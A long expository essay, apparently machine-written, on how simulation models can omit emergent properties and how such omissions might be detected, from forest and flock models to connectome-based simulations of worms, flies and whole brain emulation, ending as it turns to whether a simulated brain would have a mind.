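Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues warn in *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* that a model can also reproduce a pattern for the wrong reasons. As a stand of young plants grows, some die, and the average weight of the survivors rises along a characteristic line as their number falls. A programmer could write that line into the program as a formula, and the output would match the data even though no simulated plants competed for light. Gallagher and colleagues add that researchers tend to choose familiar patterns. Pattern-oriented modelling therefore can't help with a pattern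 that nobody has recorded.

### Changing the model

If a property is missing because the simulation is too small or too coarse, a larger or finer simulation may show it. *Reconstructing spatiotemporal dynamics of Central European natural beech forests* (Rademacher, Neuert and colleagues, 2004) compared virtual forests of different sizes. Once the inner area exceeded 40 hectares, making the forest larger did not change its behavior.

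Engineers often check that a result settles at the expected rate as the grid is refined. With many common methods, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter. Suppose that three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before, give the sideways sway of a bridge as 10.80, 10.20 and 10.05 cm. The changes are 0.60 and 0.15 cm, and their ratio is four, as expected. If the changes keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones will add up to 0.05 cm, giving a final answer of 10.00 cm. Any other ratio would suggest that the grid was still too coarse or that the program had a fault. But if the model leaves out the interaction between the air and the deck, refining the grid will never make the deck twist. Refinement also can't rule out a change that appears only in systems larger than any that have been run, like the bands in Vicsek's flocks.

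Removing a mechanism from a simulation shows what that mechanism contributes. When ecologists ran the forest model BEFORE without storm damage, they found that storms make neighbouring trees develop more in sync, because a falling beech damages the trees around it and lets in light for young ones, but make distant parts of the forest develop less in sync.

A mechanism may still matter for something else even if removing it changes nothing in one test. Male field voles sometimes kill the young of other males. Topping and colleagues found that changing how often this happened made no difference to the patterns they were testing. They kept it in the model because it is a known part of vole behaviour and they thought it might matter in studies of genetics or sparse populations. A modeller who deleted every mechanism that seemed to have no effect could easily leave out something important.

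Adding a mechanism to a simulation is the more direct way to find a missing property, and it worked for the density maximum of water. But modellers can only add mechanisms they have thought of.

### Disturbing the system

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, imagine six robots moving round a circle at a steady speed. An observer could measure their positions exactly and still not know whether each robot is chasing the one in front or following a programmed track. Stopping one robot would probably show which, because chasers would bunch up behind it, while robots on a track would keep moving at the same speed until they ran into it.

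Disturbing a system can distinguish between models that fit it equally well when it is left alone. A modeller could not choose between the two versions of the groundwater model from the undisturbed well levels, but could by pumping water from one well at a known rate. In the version where water moves twice as easily, the level around the pump falls only half as far.

Nobody can run this kind of test on the whole atmosphere, but a volcanic eruption can serve as one. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, James Hansen and colleagues used a climate model to predict that the haze would cool the Earth by about half a degree, and it did. In 2002, Brian Soden and colleagues repeated the test after removing a feedback from a climate model. Cooler air holds less water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so a cooling planet traps less heat and cools further. With this feedback switched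 off, the model cooled much less than the real planet had.

A disturbance can expose an interaction missing from a simulation only if it triggers that interaction. For example, a volcanic eruption whose effects fade within a few years can test only the fast parts of a climate model. It provides little evidence about the model's ice sheets, which respond over centuries.

### Rival models and planted omissions

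Comparing a model with an independently built one can expose mistakes peculiar to the first. Selz and Craig used this method to find that Pangu-Weather lacked the butterfly effect. Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models are more independent.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment testing whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without consulting one another, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million test cases. Nearly all the programs were very reliable, but in more than a thousand cases at least two failed together, roughly ten times as often as expected if their faults were unrelated. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Modellers who have read the same textbooks and use the same data are likely to share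 omissions too.

One can check how good any of these tests is by trying it on an artificial system whose workings are fully known. Software engineers have done something similar since the 1970s by planting faults in a program. Suppose testers find 40 of 50 planted faults, along with 20 genuine ones. If the genuine faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, the testers have found about four-fifths of them, so there were about 25 and about five remain.

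Modellers could plant omissions in the same way. One team would simulate an invented forest or flock, and a second team would observe it and build its own model. The first team would know exactly what that model lacked, so it could count how many of the omissions the tests revealed.

Simulations can also show how instruments distort measurements. Topping and colleagues put simulated traps in their simulated meadow to measure voles' movements as the field biologists had. When the traps caught voles from a wider area, the longest recorded journeys became shorter, because hardly any voles could get past the traps.

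The score from such a trial probably overstates how well the tests detect omissions, because people can only plant omissions they have thought of, and the most important ones may not have occurred to anyone.

### Finding a property without knowing what it is

Sometimes a simulation contains the property, but nobody has noticed it. Packard and Sussman's flock contained a band that was hard to see until they averaged the birds over large squares. If people know what they are looking for, they can search the output in many ways like this. Otherwise, they need a method that doesn't require a description of the property.

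In 2003, Aleš Kubík proposed comparing what the parts do together with everything they could do separately. In the notation of later researchers,

L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum

where L_whole is the set of states that the system reaches when its parts interact, L_sum is the set one gets by combining the behaviours of the parts on their own, and L_ξ is whatever belongs to L_whole but not to L_sum. One can apply the idea to histories in the Game of Life. A living cell on its own always dies at the next step, so combining any number of solitary cells gives only patterns that vanish at once. A block of four cells lasts for ever. A program using Kubík's method would flag it even if nobody had told the program what a block was.

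The difficulty is the size of L_sum. Ten birds with only six possible states each have 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million. Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, report that they could previously handle at most ten birds, for which L_sum had more than ten million states. They therefore stopped calculating L_sum and scored each state by how strongly the birds were interacting. One score is

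1 − (D − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)

where D is the sum of every bird's distance to its nearest neighbour, and D_min and D_max are the smallest and largest values of D. The score is 1 when the birds are most tightly packed and 0 when they are most scattered. Another score counts how many birds are responding to a neighbour at that moment. With these, Szabo and colleagues could analyse 4,096 birds.

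The two scores differ considerably. In the largest flock, 442 of 4,868 states fell in the top fifth of the scale on the distance score, compared with 2,583 on the counting score. Strong interaction also doesn't necessarily mean flocking, because the program counted a response each time a bird steered away from a neighbour to avoid crowding, which tends to break a flock up. And because both scores compare each state with the extremes of the same run, some state always gets a 1, even if no flock ever forms.

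Szabo and colleagues left the rate of false alarms for future work. False alarms could be a serious problem because interesting states may be rare. Suppose a run has 10,000 states, 10 of which show something new, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 110 states, of which only nine or ten show something new.

These scores can miss properties too. Both assume that the parts affect each other directly, so they may overlook a pattern that arises when the parts interact indirectly, as when people respond to a price or ants follow a trail.

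Szabo and Teo (2012) proposed a different method in *An Integrated Approach for the Validation of Emergence in Component-Based Simulation Models*. The builder states what each component is supposed to achieve, and the computer works out from this what the whole should do and flags any large departure from it. This could catch, for example, a power cut that spreads through a grid although every piece of equipment is working within its limits. But the result depends on which quantities people choose to record. Szabo and Teo mention British hospitals that were told not to keep patients waiting and responded by having a "hello nurse" greet them at the door. A program that monitored only official waiting times would have recorded an improvement.

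### Who is looking

Researchers have begun to use AI models for this kind of search. A method called ASAL adjusts a simulation's settings until its pictures match a phrase chosen by the user, as scored by a model trained on images and text. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model that uses the pictures to propose the next targets, so the search keeps moving towards something new. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language models act as the inhabitants of a simulated world with no set goals, and an "AI anthropologist" studies their behaviour afterwards.

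Such models can look through far more output than people can, and they don't need a definition of the property in advance. But they learned from pictures and writing that people made, so they are probably best at finding things that resemble what people have already described.

More computing power doesn't necessarily help either. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict a one-dimensional cellular automaton several steps ahead. Some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the rows in between. With limited computing power, the direct networks did better, apparently because they learned to recognise gliders and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, probably because they had learned the automaton's rule and were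 running it. The amount of structure measured in the networks then fell abruptly. An observer who can calculate every cell might therefore predict the automaton perfectly without noticing a glider.

Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence is subjective, because whether people see it depends on how much of the system they observe, how finely they observe it, and what they already know. In *Engineering Emergence*, Stepney, Polack and Turner reject definitions of this kind. They point out that if emergence required surprise, a glider would be emergent only the first time someone saw it. They seem right that the glider is there whether or not anyone notices it. But noticing it still depends on the observer in the ways Vega and Nowzari describe, so when a search finds nothing, the searcher may have missed a property that is present.

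### Three hundred trials and one falcon

Suppose that testers compare simulated starlings with real ones in 300 randomly chosen hours and find no failure. If the chance of a failure in any one hour is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate p were 1 per cent, the probability of such a clean record would be 0.049, and it would be lower still for higher rates. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent.

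That figure holds only for hours drawn in the same way. If the testers drew all 300 from summer afternoons, they have learned almost nothing about winter evenings, when starlings gather in their largest flocks. Even a fair draw can miss rare events. If a falcon attacks in one hour out of a thousand, a fair draw of 300 hours has a 74 per cent chance of including no attack. And a trial counts as a success whenever the testers see nothing wrong, so the figure doesn't cover properties they didn't check.

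Suppose that a starling flock closes up tightly when a falcon appears, but everyone who studies starlings works where there are no falcons. A model without this response could pass every test in this section. The held-back patterns would come from calm flocks, and simulating a larger flock or using a shorter time step wouldn't reveal the missing response. Nobody would think to add a falcon to the model or disturb the real birds with one. Rival models would lack the response too, and an automatic detector can't flag behaviour that the simulation never produces.

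Tests that share a blind spot can together miss far more omissions than independent tests would. Suppose each of five tests misses one omission in five. If they miss them independently, all five together miss 0.2⁵ of the omissions, or about one in 3,000. But if 5 per cent of omissions are invisible to every test, the five together miss at least one in 20, even though each test on its own still misses only one in five. A sixth test with the same blind spot would barely improve this. A test without it, such as observing starlings where there are falcons, would help much more.

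### Alternatives nobody has thought of

When modellers look for the cause of a mismatch, they often list the possible explanations and rule them out until one is left. This fails if the true explanation isn't on the list. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly been in this position. They accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence equally supported another that nobody had thought of yet.

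One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868, Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and offspring might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, in which case the parent's body would not need to send anything. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking alternatives too. For a simulation, the overlooked alternative might be an interaction that every model leaves out, as models left out the reactions on cloud particles before 1985.

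Some philosophers reply that science now has far more people and better instruments, so scientists overlook fewer alternatives. Stanford has answered that modern funding and peer review favour cautious projects, which could lead scientists to overlook more. There is no obvious way to measure which effect is larger.

People can detect an omission before they can imagine what it is. In 1859, Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury departed from its predicted path. Albert Einstein explained the departure 56 years later with a theory that nobody in 1859 had thought of. A persistent mismatch between a model and measurements can warn modellers in the same way, but only if the omission affects something people measure and modellers don't adjust the model until the mismatch disappears.

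Newton's theory of gravity also remained accurate enough for nearly all the predictions astronomers had tested, and Einstein's theory had to agree with those predictions to be believable. Stanford's argument is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a model leaves nothing out, but a much weaker objection to a claim about particular properties that people have checked.

A well-grounded claim of completeness is limited to stated properties, conditions and accuracy. For the vole model, one could claim that it gives the density of voles in common Danish habitats through the year, in the weather of the 1990s, to within a factor of about 1.5 on average. For BEFORE, the claim could cover the mosaic, the three stages, the ages of the canopy trees and the dead wood in central European beech forests with an inner area of more than 40 hectares, but "good agreement" would still have to be replaced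 with a number. Neither claim would cover an epidemic among the voles or a new disease of beech trees, because nobody has tested the models against such events.

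## What would a brain simulation have to include, and how would an omission show?

A brain simulation would have to include every process that noticeably affects the behaviour it is meant to reproduce. Nobody has a complete list of those processes, even for a worm with about 300 neurons. Most simulations start from what biologists can see under a microscope: neurons, the cells that carry the brain's electrical signals, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical that affects the next. A connectome is a map of both.

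In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom drew up a roadmap for copying a human brain in software. They wanted an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal mechanism as well as its outward behaviour. They distinguished eleven levels of detail and estimated how much computer memory most of them would need.

| Level | What the model represents | Memory for a human brain (terabytes) |
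|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, written as ordinary programs | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them | 0.00003 |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons, and changing synapses | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 million |
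| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10 million |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 100 million |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes in the cell | 1 billion |
| 10 | Single molecules | 310 trillion |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate |

At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two hoped for something simpler, and two suspected that an emulation might need parts of levels 8 and 9, at least at first.

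The roadmap assumes that some level above single atoms is detailed enough to simulate the brain, because finer processes affect larger ones only through a simple summary. Physicists can predict a laser's light this way, without tracking its atoms, but they can't do so for a turbulent fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain has no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They also cite evidence that small causes sometimes have large effects in the brain, from an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed.

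If a suitable level exists, nobody needs to understand how the brain works to emulate it. For example, some neuroscientists think that synchronised waves of firing bind separate perceptions together. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a correct and complete simulation of the neurons would produce those waves whether or not its makers knew about them. This guarantee follows from Bedau's definition of weak emergence, but it holds only if the simulation really is correct and complete.

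The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, thought the group had neglected this problem. In MIRI's interview *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), he says the workshop's white paper dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure. It didn't explicitly address how to work out what the parts of an unknown system do, which he thinks is necessary for deciding on a level of detail.

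### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals. In 2008, scientists knew of more than 200, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected about 50 more discoveries, because many receptors in the brain had no known chemical that binds to them. They thought an emulation would probably need to include every neuromodulator, since these chemicals affect mood, learning and perception.

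Some chemical signals also travel outside the synapses. Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes and can affect many other cells, some of them a tenth of a millimetre or more from the cell that releases it. A connectome doesn't show which cells receive these signals.

Glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, were long thought only to support neurons, but they can also excite or inhibit the ones near them. If the details of their activity matter, an emulation would need at least ten times as much memory, though it could update glia less often than neurons, because they change over seconds. A simulation might also have to include electric fields, because the current in one neuron can make its neighbours more or less likely to fire. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that these fields mattered only in a few places, such as the system for smell, and that including them would take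 fairly little computation.

The slowest processes take place inside cells. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) describe how activity switches genes on and off, which leads neurons to form new synapses and remove unused ones. They warn that some processes inside cells may affect behaviour in ways that are very hard to detect without a specific test.

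An omission of this kind might not show for days. In 1953, surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and repeat a string of digits, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of events. An emulation without the slow changes that store memories might likewise do well in an hour of tests, and the fault would become obvious only when the testers came back the next day and it didn't recognise them.

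### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Even a model with the right kinds of parts can have the wrong values for them and still behave correctly. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed this with a circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach. Three kinds of neuron in the circuit fire in turn, over and over. The researchers represented each kind by a single model neuron and joined the three with seven synapses. They gave every neuron and every synapse five or six possible settings, and simulated all the combinations:

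5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

About a fifth of these circuits fired in the right order. The researchers compared those that did with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst, and 452,516 circuits fell within the normal range on all 15. Some of these had almost the same rhythm despite very different synapses and neurons. In one pair, every property the researchers displayed differed at least threefold.

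So someone who has only the rhythm can't tell which circuit produced it. *Models Wagging the Dog* questioned whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. That doubt is fair, because a circuit that works in simulation may not exist in any lobster. But real animals do seem to differ in hidden ways. In 2012, Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed the same circuit in crabs. The rhythm sped up but kept its pattern until about 23 °C, and above that it broke down in different ways in different animals. A model fitted to a crab's rhythm at low temperatures could therefore easily mispredict its rhythm at high temperatures.

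A connectome constrains neural activity but often doesn't determine it. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" network stands in for a real brain. The "student" network has the same connections but starts with different neuron and synapse properties, and the researchers train it to reproduce the teacher's activity. In a talk on this work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reports that the connections alone often left the activity undetermined. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons removed the ambiguity, and the student's activity then agreed with the teacher's.

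This is encouraging for anyone with a connectome, because recording from every neuron in a large brain is still impossible. But the teacher and student differ only in properties that the researchers knew about and allowed to vary, so the result doesn't show how many recordings would be enough if the brain also used a kind of signal that the student lacked.

### Signals that the worm's wiring doesn't predict

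Biologists have had a map of the neurons in the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* since 1986. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the map predicts what the neurons do in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They gave worms a light-sensitive protein in every neuron and another protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. Then they held each worm still, switched on one neuron at a time with a pulse of light, and watched the other neurons in its head.

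With 113 worms, the researchers covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The researchers also simulated the experiment using the connectome. Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly, but overall the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The fit was still poor after they adjusted the strength of every connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, to match the measurements.

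One reason was that neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing them. The connectome predicted these worms' neural responses somewhat better than those of normal worms. In 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely without synapses. Some of the signals arrived within a second, about as fast as those in other pairs.

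The missing signals can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions were still poor for the mutants. The simulation also relied on assumptions about how quickly neurons respond, and the engineered worms were much less active than ordinary ones. But part of the mismatch doesn't depend on any simulation, since many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no sign of passing on a signal.

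Nobody could have found the 53 pairs by studying the connectome more closely, but biologists can map such signals once they know about them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of which neurons release each neuropeptide and which have a receptor for it. The map shows a dense network in which several of the main hubs are little-studied neurons.

### What came from the neurons

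A simulated brain can produce activity that nobody programmed. In 2015, Henry Markram and colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, representing a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. They didn't have a connectome of that piece, so they filled in the wiring using rules based on tissue samples. When they raised the simulated calcium level around the cells, which makes synapses release their chemicals more readily, the neurons switched abruptly from firing independently to firing in waves.

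Markram's team listed what they had left out, including glia, neuromodulators, changes in synapses and direct electrical connections between neurons. The switch in the model's activity shows that it was detailed enough to produce collective behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the omissions were harmless, because a network with quite different omissions might also switch.

For the fruit fly, researchers have been able to make many detailed predictions and test them in living animals. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 neurons from a connectome of the fly's brain. Every neuron follows the same simple equation:

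τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. A neuron fires when v passes −45 millivolts, and then resets. Each time it fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, raising g if the synapses are excitatory and lowering it if they are inhibitory. A resting neuron needs input from about 160 excitatory synapses at the same instant to fire.

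When Shiu and colleagues switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, as it does in a real fly. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the signal reached that neuron in only one of 100 simulations, so the response came from the wiring.

The researchers compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 per cent were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's success. In the largest experiment, they activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, and only 14 types made the proboscis extend, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 types. The model predicted that 11 types would have an effect and was right about ten, which is more impressive. Without this experiment, its overall score was 84 per cent.

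The model wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Usnea had no role in feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model also made wrong predictions about some neurons that inhibit others, because its neurons are all silent until something stimulates them, and inhibition has no effect on a silent neuron.

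### A fly in a body

A brain needs a body to do much, and behaviour produced by the software that joins the two can easily be credited to the neurons, or the reverse. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) separate the two contributions unusually clearly in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They took a connectome of 172,433 cells that covers a fly's nerve cord as well as its brain, used Shiu's equation without retuning, and put the network in a simulated body. The virtual flies walked around obstacles and reached 95 per cent of the odour sources. In a control, the researchers shuffled which neurons were connected but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, and the flies reached 18 per cent.

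A rule written by the researchers, not the neurons, worked out which way to turn. It compared the odour on the fly's left and right and multiplied the difference by a single number from the network. That number was the balance between the neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance, and it came from the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that handles learning about smells. The body model supplied the stepping pattern, and the leg neurons only set the size of the steps.

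One experiment shows that this network did little of the navigation. When the researchers disabled the mushroom body, none of 20 flies reached any of three odour sources. When they set its output by hand to about the usual value, all 20 flies reached all three. The wiring therefore produced the attraction to the odour, which the shuffled wiring mostly failed to do, but other software did the steering.

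Successful behaviour also hid a serious fault. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells respond to any one odour. In the simulated fly, 68 per cent did, and nearly the same cells responded to every odour. The simulated flies still found their way because the steering rule worked with any large positive number.

The same fault spoiled a test of learning that at first seemed to succeed. Minnick and colleagues gave simulated flies an odour together with a signal that stands for punishment, and weakened the active synapses as happens in real flies. None of the 20 flies then approached the odour. But flies given the punishment alone avoided the odour just as strongly. They hadn't learned to link the two, because most of the cells were firing all the time. After the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent, only flies that had received the odour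 and the punishment together avoided the odour.

Another omission showed up as a broken pathway. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the leap that starts an escape. In the simulation, the giant fibre failed to activate the neuron that drives the jumping muscle, because the two cells are joined mainly by an electrical connection and the connectome records only chemical synapses. Adding a connection by hand repaired the pathway. Minnick and colleagues could tell that something was missing only because biologists already knew what the giant fibre does.

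*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that, in a fly larva, the number and strength of each neuron's connections govern the rough size of the response, while the exact wiring governs where inputs go. A model with only roughly the right wiring could therefore pass a test of overall activity.

### Worms, mice and a minimum standard

The software that connects a simulated brain to a body can produce nearly all of the behavior itself if its makers train it. Minnick and colleagues cite a project that linked a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a program trained to imitate real flies. The body walked like a fly, and since worms have no legs, the walk must have come from the training.

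*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, describes a simulated network of the worm's neurons that prepare movement. It compares the network's responses with Randi's measurements, stimulating one neuron at a time. Without stimulation, the neurons for moving forwards settle at a higher level of activity than those for reversing. This preference comes from the network itself, but it is shown only in neural activity, not in a crawling worm.

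In November 2025, Tadashi Yamazaki, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues reported the largest recent mouse simulation, a model of the whole cortex with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation was not used to explain any behaviour. It showed that a computer can now run a model of that size, but it couldn't confirm that the wiring was right, because nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse cortex.

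*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. The report adds that no one had yet recorded the activity of at least 95 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest recordings covered about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in worms.

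Zanichelli and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for brain emulations. An emulation must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, represent different types of cell, and run at the speed at which neurons fire. Shiu's model falls short because it treats all neurons alike. The standard is useful for comparing projects, but it omits neuropeptides and glia, so a worm model could meet it and still lack the signals that Randi's team found.

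### Can tests of small pieces vouch for the whole?

In *Faithful simulation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) considered how to instruct a powerful AI to scan a person's brain and run an accurate copy. He hoped that if tests showed that individual neurons, the synapses between them and perhaps two interacting columns of cortex (small clusters of cells) behaved correctly, one could be confident in the whole copy. Testing only these small parts would also avoid running millions of trial brains for ten seconds each, which might amount to creating millions of people and then killing them.

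Yudkowsky saw a flaw in this plan. Suppose every simulated synapse released slightly more serotonin than the real one. Each error might be too small to notice, but errors in the same direction add up, and the copy might be a psychopath. Testers could look for such a bias by averaging over many synapses. To detect one a thousandth as large as the normal variation between synapses, they would have to measure several million, and they would still miss it if they weren't measuring serotonin. Local checks also can't reveal behaviour that appears only in larger systems, like the bands in Vicsek's flocks.

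Sandberg and Bostrom suggest simulating a small piece of brain as finely as possible, then removing details one at a time to see when its larger-scale behaviour changes. This could show that some detail is unnecessary, at least in a piece of that size. It can't show whether a process matters if the finest model also leaves it out.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging the whole system by its behaviour. One program would build the model, and a second, equally capable program would learn to tell the model's responses from those of the original. The model would be adequate if the second program couldn't tell them apart. The second program could also request measurements from inside the simulated brain, although Christiano doubted that this would help much.

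A trained judge is attractive because nobody has to list the important properties in advance. It might detect a change in someone's sense of humour that no standard test measures. Christiano thought that a powerful judge would probably find any difference that mattered, and expected Yudkowsky to consider this far too hard to rely on. But a judge can only detect differences that show up in its data, so one trained only on short conversations would miss that a copy can't form lasting memories.

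Linssen and Koene recommend a large battery of tests instead. Some compare network activity, including how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, and how closely groups of neurons synchronize. Others compare the emulation with the person on mazes, language tasks, tests of short-term memory and questions about personal memories. The emulation should match the person even where the person does poorly, so if the person has dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

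Testing at both levels helps because each can expose faults that the other misses. The simulated fly walked to the odour well, but checking how many of its cells responded revealed the fault. A battery of tests can also detect properties that the simulation has but the original doesn't. Linssen and Koene point out that if a simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons may fire together when real ones would not. This false synchrony disappears as the steps get shorter.

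Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". Nobody knows which tests are essential or how closely the scores have to match, and neuroscientists can't yet read the meaning of most patterns of firing. Being copied might also change a person, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation immediately after copying.

*The Brain Emulation Challenge*, from the Carboncopies foundation, lets researchers practise on artificial brains whose workings are fully known. A program grows virtual neurons, connects them into a circuit with a known function, and produces the images that a microscope would have taken of this tissue. Competing teams try to rebuild the circuit from these images, and the organisers score the rebuilt circuit's structure, its activity and whether it performs the function. The tasks start simple and become harder.

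This applies the idea of testing methods on an invented system, and it answers part of Koene's complaint about the roadmap. If a team can't recover a circuit from perfect images of simple tissue, we have little reason to trust its reconstruction of a real brain. Success is weaker evidence, because the virtual tissue contains only the processes its makers included. A team could win every round with a method that ignores neuropeptides.

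### Why one brain can't be matched moment by moment

The most obvious test, starting a brain and its emulation in the same state and checking whether they do the same things, can work only briefly if the brain is chaotic, because tiny differences between the two would soon grow large. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a network of only three neurons can be chaotic, so a brain very likely is too.

In 2010, Michael London and colleagues estimated that a single extra spike in one neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons that receive its signals. If each of those had the same effect, there would be about 17 million extra spikes after five steps. In a real brain the growth soon levels off, partly because many neurons inhibit others, but by then the exact pattern of firing is different.

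Better scanning would delay the divergence between a brain and its emulation only slightly. If the difference doubled every 50 milliseconds, a scan a million times more accurate would add about twenty doublings, or one second, before the two diverged. The brain is also noisy, so even the original, restarted from exactly the same state, would soon do something different from what it did the first time.

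That suggests a more reasonable standard: the emulation should differ from the original no more than the original would differ from itself. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulation whose errors are smaller than the brain's own random fluctuations would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original might have behaved. However, the errors must not be biased in one direction, or Yudkowsky's objection applies again.

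Nobody can restart a living brain, but testers can examine a person on several days to see how much the results vary. If someone's reaction time typically changes by 15 milliseconds from one day to the next, an emulation that is 5 milliseconds slower is well within the normal range. If the emulation is slower by a third of the usual variation on each of 100 independent tests, it would pass each test taken alone, but the combined results would show a clear difference because random variation would largely cancel out.

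Testers should also give the originals the same tests. Prinz and colleagues accepted a model circuit only if it fell within the normal range on all 15 measures, and they set each range to include about 95 per cent of lobsters. A healthy lobster's chance of passing all 15 would be only about even if the measures were independent, and it is higher because they are not. In the same way, a person could fail a strict enough set of tests designed to recognise them.

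Testing an emulation's fidelity also requires deciding which differences matter to the person and to those who know them. Yudkowsky points out that one could describe the brain as a device for computing whether the total number of synapse activations is odd or even. No emulation would get that right for more than a moment, but the error wouldn't matter to anyone in the way that a shorter temper or forgetting a sister's name would.

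## Would a simulated brain have a mind, and could anyone tell if it did not?

A simulated brain that worked would have at least some parts of a mind, such as the ability to solve problems. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether it would also have experiences. If it had none, its behaviour would probably not show it, because an accurate simulation of a person would talk about feelings just as the person does.

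A simulated calculation is a real calculation. If a program simulates an accountant adding up a column of figures, the total is correct and can go on a real tax return. Adding means getting from the figures to the total by suitable steps, whether neurons, beads or transistors carry them out. A simulated storm, however, doesn't make anything wet, because wetness depends on water clinging to a surface and the computer produces no water.

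Intelligence is like the calculation. The neuroscientist Seth defines it by what a system can do in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, so a simulated brain that solves an unfamiliar problem is intelligent. Memory is mostly like the calculation too. A simulated copy of someone's brain that gives its sister's name when asked and recognises her at the door has stored and retrieved the information. Whether it really remembers her wedding, or only has a record of a day somebody else lived, depends on whether the copy is the same person as the original.

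Conscious experience is the difficult case. A toothache has typical causes and effects, and a simulation could reproduce all of them. But a toothache also hurts, and it isn't obvious whether the hurting consists of those causes and effects, as adding consists of its steps, or depends on what the brain is made of, as wetness depends on water.

### The room and the water pipes

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched.

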